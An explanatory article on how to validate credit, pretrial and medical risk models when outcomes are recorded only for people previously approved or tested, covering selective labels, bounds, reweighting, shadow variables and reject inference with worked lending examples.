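# Validating AI decisions for populations with no historical ground truth

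## Decisions about people whose outcomes were never recorded

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, who is released before trial, who gets a diagnostic test and who gets a job. Such a model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely a later event is, such as defaulting on a loan. Before an institution relies on these estimates, it has to check them, usually by comparing them with what later happened to people. Analysts call the outcome that actually occurred the ground truth, and the recorded outcome for one person, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", a label.

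Comparing an AI's decisions with recorded outcomes is difficult when an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were recorded. A bank that turns an applicant away never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether the defendant fails to return. Employers likewise see the work only of the people they hired. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) points out that medical researchers have long known a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test.

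The evidence lacks outcomes for refused applicants. It also lacks them for people who never applied or who left no records, and these people may resemble nobody in the data. In other cases, a label exists but records something other than the intended outcome. A method that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Validation on held-out cases

To validate a model, an analyst usually gathers past cases that have labels, sets some aside at random and fits the model to the rest. The model then scores the held-out cases, and the analyst compares the scores with the labels. Holding cases back guards against a model that fits its training data closely but performs poorly on new cases. But a random split only makes the test cases resemble the training cases, and both may differ from the target population, meaning everyone the institution will use the model on.

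Two measures recur in lending, the bad rate and the AUC (area under the curve). The bad rate is the share of borrowers who default, under a stated definition of default. In the microloan data used in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a borrower counts as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. A different cut-off would give a different bad rate for the same loans. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, analysts also check whether the estimated risks are calibrated. For example, about 10% of people with an estimated risk of 10% should default.

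### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender received 1,000 loan applications last year. It approved 600 and refused 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 defaulted and 570 repaid. The lender now wants to replace its approval policy with a new model and to start lending to people in the area who have no credit file, none of whom were among the 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Number | Features on record | Outcomes on record |
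|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 600 | Yes | 30 defaulted, 570 repaid |
| Refused applicants | 400 | Yes | None |
| People with no credit file | Outside the 1,000 | Nothing from credit records | None |

X stands for an applicant's recorded features, such as income and past debts. D is the decision, 1 if the applicant got the loan and 0 if not. Y is what would happen if the applicant got the loan, 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The model f estimates the risk of default as f(X). The lender's files don't contain Y for any of the 400 refused applicants, because those loans were never made.

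Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe consumer lending, pretrial release and medical testing in nearly the same notation, and mention hiring as a further case. They also note that D can combine several people's choices. For example, a loan exists only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts the terms.

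Accepted-only evaluation measures a model's performance on only the approved people, here the 600. Assume the lender trained f on loans from earlier years, so none of the 600 were in its training data. The bad rate is 30/600, or 5%. The 30 defaulters and 570 repayers form 30 × 570 = 17,100 pairs, and if f gives the defaulter the higher risk in 13,680 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Both figures correctly describe the 600.

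Neither number involves the 400 refused applicants. If they would have defaulted at the same 5%, the bad rate among all 1,000 would also be 5%. If they would have defaulted at 30%, they would have added 120 defaults and raised the overall bad rate to 15%. The lender's records would be identical in both cases.

This matters most when the lender changes its policy. Suppose f would approve 500 of the 600 past borrowers, plus 100 people the old policy refused. The lender can look up how many of the 100 borrowers it would now drop defaulted, but it has no repayment records for the 100 people it would newly admit, and whether the new model is an improvement depends on how many of them would repay.

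A few lenders have approved some applicants at random. Their outcomes represent all applicants, so researchers can use them to measure the error in estimates based only on accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had 1,967 such cases from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The bad rate was 39% among the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted normally and 66% in the random sample. AUC estimates from accepted applicants differed from the AUC on the random sample by about 0.12, which is a large error because AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

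In the simulation of repeated lending rounds, the gap was wider still. Accepted-only evaluation predicted a bad rate of about 1.4% among the applicants the model would approve, but the actual rate was about 21%. Monedo's borrowers defaulted far more often than a mainstream bank's would, so the size of these gaps may not generalize to other lenders. It is less surprising that accepted-only evaluation underestimated the bad rate, because the people the old policy refused were riskier on average if that policy screened any better than chance.

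### Refused applicants

How much a lender can infer about the 400 applicants it refused depends on how it chose them. The favourable case is selection on observables, where approval (D = 1) is unrelated to the outcome (Y) among people with the same recorded features (X), so P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X). Statisticians also call labels of this kind missing at random, which is confusing because the approvals as a whole may be far from random. A lender comes close to this case if software applies one documented scorecard to every application and nobody overrides it, because two applicants with identical X then get identical treatment, whether or not they would have repaid.

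Under unmeasured confounding, something outside X affects both the decision and the outcome. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment (a court order over an unpaid debt) that is missing from the model's data. Approved people with a given X are then safer than refused people with the same X, and the labels are missing not at random. A lender can also create this problem later if it removes a feature that the old scorecard used to comply with a privacy rule, because the old decisions then depend on something missing from the new data.

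Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that analysts cannot test selection on observables directly from the data. A direct test would require the outcomes of the people who were refused.

Confounding can reverse a model's ranking of patients as well as make it less accurate. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive test. The label was whether the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients, so in the untested group the models tended to rank safer patients as riskier.

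The explanation they propose is that doctors are unlikely to send someone with a normal-looking ECG for an invasive test unless something else is worrying, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood marker. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill. A model trained only on ECGs from tested patients will learn that pattern, even though it does not hold among untested patients.

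Untested patients have no catheterization result, so the team judged the models on whether these patients had major cardiac events within 30 days, which is a rough substitute. The change of outcome probably does not explain the whole drop in performance, since models trained at another hospital on heart attacks that show clearly on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71. A similar error would arise in lending if a loan officer approved weak-looking applications only from people known locally to be reliable, because a model trained on those loans would rate weak applications as safe.

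Even a lender with no confounding needs overlap, the condition that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of approval, and so of a recorded outcome. In practice, this condition is in tension with selection on observables. A strict, fully documented cut-off rules out hidden reasons for a decision, but it also gives everyone below it no chance of approval.

The online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans, according to Mansouri (2026) in *Hidden Tails*. The minimum credit score was 660. 46% of applications (180,903) fell below it, and another 23,097 had no standardized score on record. None of these applications led to a loan, so reweighting the 53,367 borrowers cannot make up for the missing groups. Analysts can at least look for such gaps, because the features of refused applicants are on file. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018),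 in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue more generally that the standard corrections for selection bias often fail under selective labels, even when no unobserved factor is involved.

Even when both conditions hold, an uncorrected AUC computed only on accepted people can mislead. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin et al., 2022) reports simulations with a correctly specified model in which selection on recorded features alone biased the AUC, while calibration stayed accurate. The AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of people with different outcomes, so it depends on who is available to form the pairs. Removing the obviously risky applicants leaves pairs that are harder to rank. In these simulations, standard weighting methods recovered the full-population figures by counting an observed person more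 heavily when most people like them went unobserved. Lenders use their own techniques, called reject inference, to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid.

### People with thin files or none

A refused applicant has no recorded outcome (Y), but the lender still has the data from their application (X). A thin-file person has a credit record too short to score reliably, and a no-file person has no credit record, so much of X is missing as well as Y. The same can be true of almost everyone when a lender enters a new country.

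Analysts who apply a model to a new population often assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of people changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a lender that has served salaried workers starts lending to market traders, who more often have low incomes. Under covariate shift, a trader and a salaried worker with the same income, debts and payment history default at the same rate, so the lender can reweight its data on existing borrowers to match the traders.

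The assumption is hard to even state for people with no credit file, because "no missed payments" can mean either ten years of prompt repayment or never having had a loan. Ulichney and Coston class covariate shift among the assumptions that the available data cannot directly test, and observe that it often occurs together with selective labels. In their example, researchers developed clinical tools on mostly white patients, with outcomes recorded only for those who had follow-up. Hospitals later used the tools on far more diverse populations.

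The standard count of such people in the United States comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which estimated in 2015 that about 26 million adults were "credit invisible", meaning they had no credit record. Other writers have repeated that figure, but it was too high. Kambara and Luce (2025), in the Bureau's *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explain that the original data lacked records containing only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. They correct the estimate for December 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. Most of this decrease is offset by an increase in the share of adults with a record but no score, from 8.3% to 12.7%, so the two groups together shrink only from 19.3% to 18.5% of adults.

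The Bureau's latest estimate is that in December 2020, 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record, and about 25 million more (9.8% of the 258 million adults) had a record but no score. This second group includes the 3.9% of adults who had too little history to score (thin files in the strict sense) and the 5.9% who had a stale record with no recent activity. Kambara and Luce call both "unscored" because the count relies on one commercial scoring model, and another model might score some of them.

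Global estimates are larger and less precise. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the International Finance Corporation, puts the number of people without adequate credit histories at 3 billion. The World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025) counts a narrower group, the 1.3 billion adults with no financial account, about 900 million of whom own a mobile phone. Lenders use data on phone use and other alternative data, meaning information from outside the traditional credit record, to fill in the missing characteristics (X) of people like these, but such data does not supply their missing repayment outcomes (Y).

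### Labels that record something else

A dataset can also look complete because missing outcomes were filled in with an assumed value. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical studies that record every patient without a test result as negative. If doctors test women for heart disease less often than men, women with undetected disease are recorded as healthy, and a model can match those labels perfectly while missing the same patients the doctors missed. The lender in the example would be doing something similar if it recorded all 400 applicants it refused as having defaulted.

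Researchers sometimes use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest, because nothing better exists. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) draws its African evidence from data labeled by whether each person has a bank account. The paper acknowledges the substitution and treats its results as an audit of who gains access to a lender, not of who repays. Account ownership depends partly on where banks have put their branches, while default can be recorded only for people a lender has already approved.

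If a loan was meant to leave the borrower better off, default may be only a proxy for whether it did. Someone who kept up the payments by falling behind on the rent is still recorded as "repaid". Approving more applicants at random would not solve this problem, because it would only produce more labels of the same kind.

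## Theory: what selected outcomes can and cannot reveal

The lender with 1,000 applicants knows that 30 of the 600 people it approved defaulted, but it has no repayment records for the 400 it refused. The bad rate among all 1,000 is 3% if none of the 400 would have defaulted and 43% if all of them would have. These figures are bounds, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that are consistent with the data and stated assumptions. Rambachan and colleagues credit the foundational work on bounds for selectively observed outcomes to the economist Charles Manski, citing papers from 1989 onward.

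The bounds are 40 percentage points apart because the lender refused 40% of applicants. Data on more applicants would not narrow the gap if the approval rate stayed the same. At LendingClub, about 86% of the 2012 applications led to no loan, so the gap would be about 86 points.

Assumptions about the refused applicants narrow the range. For example, the lender might assume they would have defaulted at one to four times the 5% rate of approved applicants.

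| Assumption about the 400 refused applicants | Defaults among them | Bad rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 400 | 3% to 43% |
| One to four times the approved rate | 20 to 80 | 5% to 11% |
| Same rate as approved applicants | 20 | 5% |

The lower limit of one rests on the belief that the old policy screened no worse than chance. The upper limit of four is a judgment, and the repayment records of approved borrowers can't show whether it is a better choice than three or six. But anyone who disagrees with the lender can put in a different number and see how the answer changes.

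Bounds can also show whether a decision depends on the missing outcomes. Suppose the lender's new model would keep 500 of the old borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted, and add 100 people the old policy refused. With no assumptions about those 100, the new policy's bad rate is between 3.3% and 20%. If they default at one to four times the old policy's 5% rate, the new policy's bad rate is between 4.2% and 6.7%, so it could still be better or worse than the old one. The new policy has the lower bad rate only if fewer than 10 of the 100 would default, so the lender can narrow its investigation to that question.

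### Estimating a model's error in a new population

With stronger assumptions, an analyst can replace the range with a single estimate, even for a population with no recorded outcomes at all. Ulichney and Coston consider a source population, where an earlier decision determined whose outcomes are on record, and a target population, where the analyst has only people's features. They want to know the target risk, which is the average loss of a model f in the target population. The loss, L, can be any measure of the error for one person, such as the absolute difference between f(X) and Y. Their method rests on four assumptions:

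- Selection on observables holds in the source population.
- The two populations differ only by covariate shift, so people with the same features have the same risk in both.
- Every kind of person in the source population had at least some minimum chance of having an outcome recorded.
- No kind of person is more than some fixed number of times as common in the target population as in the source population. This excludes people who appear only in the target.

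The last two assumptions together amount to overlap. Analysts can partly check the third from the data and look for violations of the fourth by comparing the features of the two populations. They cannot directly check the first two.

The argument takes three steps. The target risk is the average, over people in the target population, of the expected loss for someone with their features. Under covariate shift, that expected loss is the same for people in the source population with the same features. Under selection on observables, it is also the same for the people in the source population whose outcomes are on record. The analyst can therefore estimate μ(X), the average loss among recorded people with features X, and average it over the target population. The same quantity can also be written as a weighted average over the source population:

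target risk = E_target[μ(X)] = E_source[ (p_T(X) / p_S(X)) × (D / π_S(X)) × L ]

Here p_T(X) and p_S(X) measure how common features X are in the target and source populations, and π_S(X) is the chance that a source person with those features has a recorded outcome. The first weight is larger for people whose features are more common in the target than in the source, and the second is larger for people whose features make a recorded outcome less likely. D is 0 for people without recorded outcomes, which removes them from the sum.

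Suppose 400 of the lender's 1,000 applicants had low incomes and 600 had high incomes. It approved 100 of the low-income applicants, of whom 10 defaulted, and 500 of the high-income applicants, of whom 20 defaulted. It now wants to lend in an area where 80% of people have low incomes. If L is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, the formula gives the bad rate. Low-income people are twice as common in the new area (80% against 40%) and the lender approved one in four of them, so each low-income borrower gets a weight of 2 × 4 = 8. High-income people are a third as common (20% against 60%) and the lender approved five in six of them, so each high-income borrower gets a weight of 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.4. The weighted number of defaults is 8 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 88, so the estimated bad rate is 88/1,000, or 8.8%. Weighting each group's default rate by its share of the new area gives the same answer, since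 80% of 10% plus 20% of 4% is also 8.8%.

Large weights make the estimate fragile. If 12 low-income borrowers had defaulted instead of 10, the estimate would have been 10.4%.

With many features, the analyst has to estimate both μ(X) and the weights, and either estimate could be wrong. Ulichney and Coston's estimator combines the two. It averages the estimated μ(X) over the target population, then corrects the result by adding the weighted average of its errors on people with recorded outcomes. Suppose the lender's regression wrongly put the default rate of low-income borrowers at 6%. The uncorrected estimate for the new area would be 5.6%. But 10 low-income borrowers defaulted where the regression predicted 6. Each of these 4 extra defaults has a weight of 8, so the correction adds 32/1,000, or 3.2 points, and brings the estimate back to 8.8%.

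Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either μ(X) or the weights are right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors, which is much smaller than either. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine learning models for both, provided they fit them on data not used for the final estimate, and still compute ordinary confidence intervals. However, double robustness protects only against poor estimates of μ(X) or the weights. If selection on observables is false, even a perfect estimate of μ(X) describes the approved applicants and not the refused ones.

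Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In the first experiment, they used real patient features but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome. At all three hospitals, the new estimator had less bias than correcting only for covariate shift, correcting only for selective labels, or simply multiplying the two weights. On a measure that also counts random variation, correcting only for covariate shift did about as well as the new estimator at one hospital, and correcting only for selective labels did about as well at another.

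The second experiment used real results from laboratory tests that doctors had ordered for only some patients. The methods sometimes disagreed substantially, but because the untested patients had no results, there was no way to tell which method was right. The evidence that the estimator is accurate therefore comes from simulations.

The researchers also ran simulations that broke each assumption in turn. Every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both selection and outcomes, or when people with identical features had different risks in the two populations. Analysts cannot directly check either of these assumptions. The new estimator held up much better when the researchers broke the assumptions that can be checked, by removing outcomes for some kinds of people or making the two populations less alike.

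### When testing depends on information the model lacks

In the electrocardiogram (ECG) study described earlier, models trained only on tested patients tended to rank untested patients backwards. Schubert and colleagues show mathematically how even a model that estimates risk perfectly among tested patients can do this.

Suppose 5% of patients have a form of heart disease that does not show on an ECG. Of 1,000 patients whose ECGs look normal, 50 have the hidden disease, and doctors test 45 of these because of their symptoms. Doctors also test 95 of the other 950. The hidden disease is then present in 45 of the 140 tested patients (32%) and 5 of the 860 untested patients (0.6%). If doctors test nearly everyone with an alarming ECG, whatever their symptoms, about 5% of those tested patients will have the hidden disease. A model trained on tested patients will therefore associate a normal ECG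 with hidden disease. If this effect is larger than the effect of the extra visible disease among patients with alarming ECGs, the model will rank patients with normal ECGs as riskier.

In the researchers' simulation, this reversal needed both hidden disease and selective testing. When hidden disease made up 70% of cases and testing was random, the model still ranked untested patients better than chance. As testing came to depend more on signs the model lacked, its AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38. Reweighting the tested patients using only the model's inputs did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting them with the true testing probabilities prevented it, but those probabilities depended on information the model lacked.

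Changing the label helped more. The team trained one model to detect heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, and another to detect unstable angina, which may not. Among untested patients, the rate of major cardiac events within 30 days rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest scores on the blocked-artery model to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. On the unstable-angina model, it fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing labels that a model can detect from its inputs, but a model trained only on heart attacks that show on an ECG may miss patients whose heart attacks don't.

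### Groups with no recorded outcomes

Reweighting cannot make up for the missing outcomes of people who had no chance of approval, but software will still produce an estimate for them. A regression fitted to borrowers with credit scores above 660 will return a default rate for someone with a score of 550, but that number is an extrapolation that depends on the curve the analyst chose. Two curves can fit the existing borrowers equally well and predict very different default rates at 550, and the lender has no loans at that score to show which is right. Ulichney and Coston's estimator stayed unbiased when they removed outcomes from one end of the range, but this was a simulation, so they decided how outcomes behaved in the missing part.

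This is the usual situation for people with no credit file. If a lender has never lent to anyone like them, the bounds on their default rate are 0% and 100%. Alternative data can help if some past borrowers have the same kind of data. For example, a lender could compare an applicant's bank transactions with those of borrowers who do have credit files. This assumes that people with the same transactions default at the same rate whether or not they have a file, and the lender could only test that by lending to people without files.

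Estimates also become unreliable when the chance of approval is very low but not zero. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed 9,780 consumer credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few accepted borrowers had to represent many refused applicants, and one had a weight of 307. After weighting, the 4,000 accepted loans were about as informative as 342 equally weighted ones. Dropping the new customers reduced the largest weight to 50 but excluded the people the bank most needed to learn about.

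### Limits on unmeasured confounding

Analysts who doubt that selection on observables holds exactly can assume that it is not too badly wrong. The one-to-four-times assumption in the running example is of this kind. Rambachan and colleagues develop the general version. For each set of features X, the analyst states the lowest and highest plausible values of

P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X)

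which is the difference in default risk between refused and approved people who look the same on paper. Setting both limits to zero gives selection on observables, and setting them as wide as possible gives Manski's worst-case bounds. The method then produces bounds on the model's performance, including its mean squared error and its true and false positive rates. It still requires overlap, because it starts from the default rate of approved people with each set of features.

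Rambachan and colleagues suggest deriving the limits from substitute outcomes, such as default on other credit products, or from differences between decision-makers. They limit the difference in outcomes rather than the influence of hidden information on the decision, because it is hard to reason about what influenced past judges, doctors or managers.

An analyst who has no basis for setting a limit on confounding can calculate how much would overturn a conclusion. When Rambachan and colleagues ignored confounding in data from a large Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated the "breakdown" level of confounding, at which this difference would disappear. The data cannot show whether there is that much confounding, but people who know the bank's lending process can judge whether it is plausible.

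Even a modest allowance for selection on unrecorded information can leave the signs of most coefficients uncertain. Bücker took nine coefficients that were statistically significant in a scorecard fitted to the German bank's accepted existing customers. Bücker then assumed that applicants who would repay could be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as applicants with the same recorded features who would default. Five of the nine coefficients kept the same sign throughout the resulting bounds. When the bounds also allowed for sampling error, only the coefficient for the lowest credit-bureau class did.

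### Known population rates

Information from outside the dataset can also narrow the possibilities. If the lender knew that 8% of all 1,000 applicants would default, it could work out that 50 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, but not which 50.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, apply this idea to medicine, where public health researchers often know how common a disease is. Their model generalizes the Heckman selection model from economics and includes an unrecorded factor that affects both a patient's risk and the decision to test. They constrain the model by fixing the overall rate of disease and by assuming that certain features, such as height, affect testing only through their effect on risk.

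The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. This constraint corrected the model's estimate of how cancer risk changes with age. Without it, the model estimated that risk rises and then falls, contrary to medical evidence. British women are not routinely invited for screening until they are 50, so younger women who get tested tend to be at unusually high risk, and the unconstrained model wrongly extended their risk to untested women of the same age.

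Balachandar and colleagues also partly checked the model on untested women, using those who attended a later follow-up visit. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk were diagnosed with cancer during the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer models. The women who returned may differ from those who did not, but most studies of selective labels have less evidence about unselected people.

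This would be harder in lending. Health services can estimate how common a disease is across a whole population, but a lender has no equivalent figure for how people would repay loans they never received.

### Shadow variables

Another approach uses a shadow variable, a recorded feature that helps predict the outcome but has no influence on the decision among people with the same outcome and the same other features. Suppose the lender records whether applicants have a certain trait, and 60% of approved defaulters have it but only 20% of approved repayers. If the trait is a shadow variable, the same percentages should hold among refused applicants who would have defaulted and those who would have repaid. Suppose also that 104 of the 400 refused applicants, or 26%, have the trait. The lender can then conclude that 15% of the refused applicants, or 60 people, would have defaulted, because 15%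 of 60% plus 85% of 20% is 26%. This makes the overall bad rate 9%.

This works even when approval depends on unrecorded information about the outcome, but the trait has to predict default well. If 21% of defaulters and 20% of repayers had the trait, finding it in 80 of the 400 refused applicants would imply that none of them would have defaulted, while finding it in 84 would imply that all of them would have.

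The German bank's data show how hard it is to find a good shadow variable. In 2013, Bücker and coauthors used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address because, of the 13 features in the bank's scorecard, it had the weakest link to acceptance. In the reanalysis, Bücker found that it also had almost no link to repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test where a useful variable should score at least 10. The original analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for applicants who would repay as for otherwise similar applicants who would default. Bücker's new range for that ratio is 1.6 to about 630,000, and Bücker has not established that the method used to calculate the range is reliable in this case. The data therefore do not identify how strongly acceptance depended on unrecorded signs of creditworthiness, which is what the original method was meant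 to correct for.

None of the other features was a good substitute, because the only one that predicted repayment well enough, the credit bureau score, also strongly affected acceptance. Bücker found the same problem in LendingClub's 2014 data, where all six features tested affected acceptance.

Bücker also proves that this did not happen by chance. A scorecard built to predict default will use any feature that helps it do so, and a feature it uses cannot be a shadow variable. Features that the scorecard uses only a little are also ruled out, since in Bücker's calculations a feature became usable only when the scorecard missed its contribution entirely. The remaining candidates are features that matter in a way the scorecard could not represent, such as a combination of two features in a scorecard that only adds up points. A feature might also qualify if the analyst is interested in an outcome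 other than the one the scorecard predicts, or if the bank built the scorecard on a different population.

### Selection and disadvantaged groups

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on loans approved by a prejudiced officer can favor the group the officer is prejudiced against. Suppose the officer requires most applicants to seem at least 80% likely to repay, but requires 95% from a disadvantaged group. The officer also relies on impressions from interviews, which are not in the data. Members of the group who get loans will then have made unusually good impressions, and they will repay more often than other members with the same recorded features. A model trained on these loans will overestimate how often the group repays. Its predictions for the group become more favorable as the officer's prejudice increases, an effect that Rambachan and Roth call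 bias reversal.

A model that is more favorable to the group is not necessarily more accurate, because its overestimate of the group's repayment also grows with the officer's prejudice. Evaluating the model only on approved applicants would not reveal this error, since the approved members of the group really do repay well.

A model trained to predict the loan officer's decision instead of repayment becomes less favorable to a group as the officer's prejudice against it grows. The same happens if the lender records everyone it refused as having defaulted. Rambachan and Roth found this pattern and its reverse in simulations based on New York City police stops, where prejudice leads to more searches. As the simulated searches became more biased against African Americans, a model trained on what the searches found became more favorable to them, while a model trained on the decision to search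 became less favorable.

These results assume that prejudice takes the form of a different threshold and that outcomes are recorded fairly. They also assume that the model can use group membership. If it cannot, the effect may go in either direction, depending on how well other features reveal a person's group and which applicants were close to the threshold.

A regulator may want to know whether a lender could replace its current rule with one that is fairer and no less accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies what the regulator can conclude when labels are missing. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule improves one of these three numbers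 without worsening another.

Their test assumes that the current rule would have been right about every person whose outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favorable to the rule. Consider 100 similar applicants whom the current rule would refuse. Suppose staff approved 80 of them, and 70 repaid and 10 defaulted. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, refusing everyone is wrong 70 times and approving everyone is wrong 30 times, so approval is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. But if staff had approved only 30, of whom 27 repaid, refusing everyone could be wrong as few as 27 times and approving everyone as many as 73 times. The current rule could then be the more accurate one, given these records.

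Liu and colleagues prove that if the current rule is off the frontier even under these favourable assumptions, some single alternative rule makes fewer errors in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, and does not widen the gap in approval rates. If the current rule passes the test, it may or may not be on the frontier.

The proof makes no assumption about why past decision-makers approved applicants, but it requires some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults for every kind of applicant. A lender with a strict cut-off therefore could not apply it to people below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues are still developing a version that accounts for sampling error. They already have one for the easier case where selection on observables and overlap both hold, and an analyst can use it to test statistically whether a fairer and equally accurate rule exists.

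## Tests of reject inference against known outcomes

Lenders have used reject inference for decades, usually without being able to check the results. Some methods assign assumed outcomes to refused applicants, and others use approved applicants to represent them, so that a new model can learn from data closer to the full set of applicants. A proper test needs a lender that has approved people it would normally refuse, and researchers have found very few such lenders.

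### Six methods and what they assume

The simplest method labels every refused applicant as bad. The lender with 1,000 applicants would add 400 defaults to the 30 it recorded and train its new model on all 1,000. These labels are correct only if the old policy never refused anyone who would have repaid.

Hard cutoff augmentation uses a model to label refused applicants. The lender trains a model on its 600 approved applicants and scores the 400 refused ones. It labels those above a chosen risk as bad and the rest as good, then trains a new model on all 1,000 applicants. This assumes that the first model is right about refused applicants, in which case there is little need for a second. Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, point out that the procedure then barely changes the model's coefficients. However, it makes them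 look more precise than they are, because the software counts the invented labels as real observations.

Parcelling divides the scores into bands. The lender calculates the default rate of approved applicants in each band, then labels refused applicants in that band at random, so that the share labeled bad equals the approved rate or some multiple of it. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, call this multiple a prejudice factor. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into three bands:

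| Score band | Approved | Defaults among approved | Refused | Labeled bad, multiplier 1 | Labeled bad, multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 300 | 3 (1%) | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium risk | 200 | 10 (5%) | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| High risk | 100 | 17 (17%) | 200 | 34 | 68 |
| All | 600 | 30 (5%) | 400 | 40 | 80 |

The last two columns are averages, since the labels are random. With a multiplier of 1, the refused applicants get a bad rate of 10%, twice that of the approved ones, only because more of them are in the high-risk band. A multiplier of 2 doubles this to 20% and raises the bad rate among all 1,000 applicants from 7% to 11%. A hard cutoff would be much cruder. If everyone's score matched the average for their band, a cutoff at 15% would label all 200 high-risk refused applicants bad, and one at 20% would label none of them bad.

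*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes parcelling as suitable when labels are missing not at random. That is true only if the lender picks the right multiplier, which it cannot determine from its own repayment records. Lenders usually assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, give two reasons why this assumption can be wrong. Some people without a loan were accepted but never returned the contract, perhaps because they had a better offer elsewhere. Staff also sometimes lend to applicants the scorecard rejected, having seen proof that they are reliable.

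In reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, the lender models each applicant's chance of approval and weights approved applicants by its inverse, as in the previous section. Refused applicants receive no labels. The method again depends on selection on observables and on overlap.

The Heckman two-step model tries to allow for unmeasured confounding. The lender first models approval using both approved and refused applicants. Someone approved despite a weak file probably had something else in their favor, and the approval model gives an estimate of how much. The lender then adds this estimate as a feature in the model of default. The method assumes that the unrecorded influences on approval and default follow a normal distribution. In practice it also needs a feature that affects approval but not default, which is the reverse of a shadow variable. A related model, the bivariate probit,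 estimates both equations together and suits yes-or-no outcomes.

Self-learning starts like hard cutoff augmentation but labels only the refused applicants with the most confident predictions. The lender adds these people to the training data, retrains the model, scores the remaining refused applicants and repeats the process. The method assumes that confident predictions are usually right. But a model can make confident predictions about people unlike anyone in its training data, and a wrong label in one round affects every later round.

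### The dispute over whether reject inference can work

Hand and Henley objected to reweighting in their 1993 paper *Can reject inference ever work?* As Crook and Banasik restate the objection, it depends on what information the new model has. If the old approval rule used something relevant that the new model lacks, reject inference seems unsupported, because reweighting cannot correct the unmeasured confounding. If the new model has everything the old rule used, reject inference seems unnecessary, because selection on observables holds and the lender can learn the risk from approved applicants alone.

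Between these two cases, a model can have all the right features and still fit them badly. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) gives the example of a straight line that fits the safer applicants well when the true relation curves among riskier ones. Giving more weight to borderline borrowers can improve the fit where lending decisions are hardest, but the fit then relies on fewer people. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that logistic regression, the traditional choice for scorecards, is unaffected by this kind of selection if its assumptions hold, while tree-based models can be biased by it.

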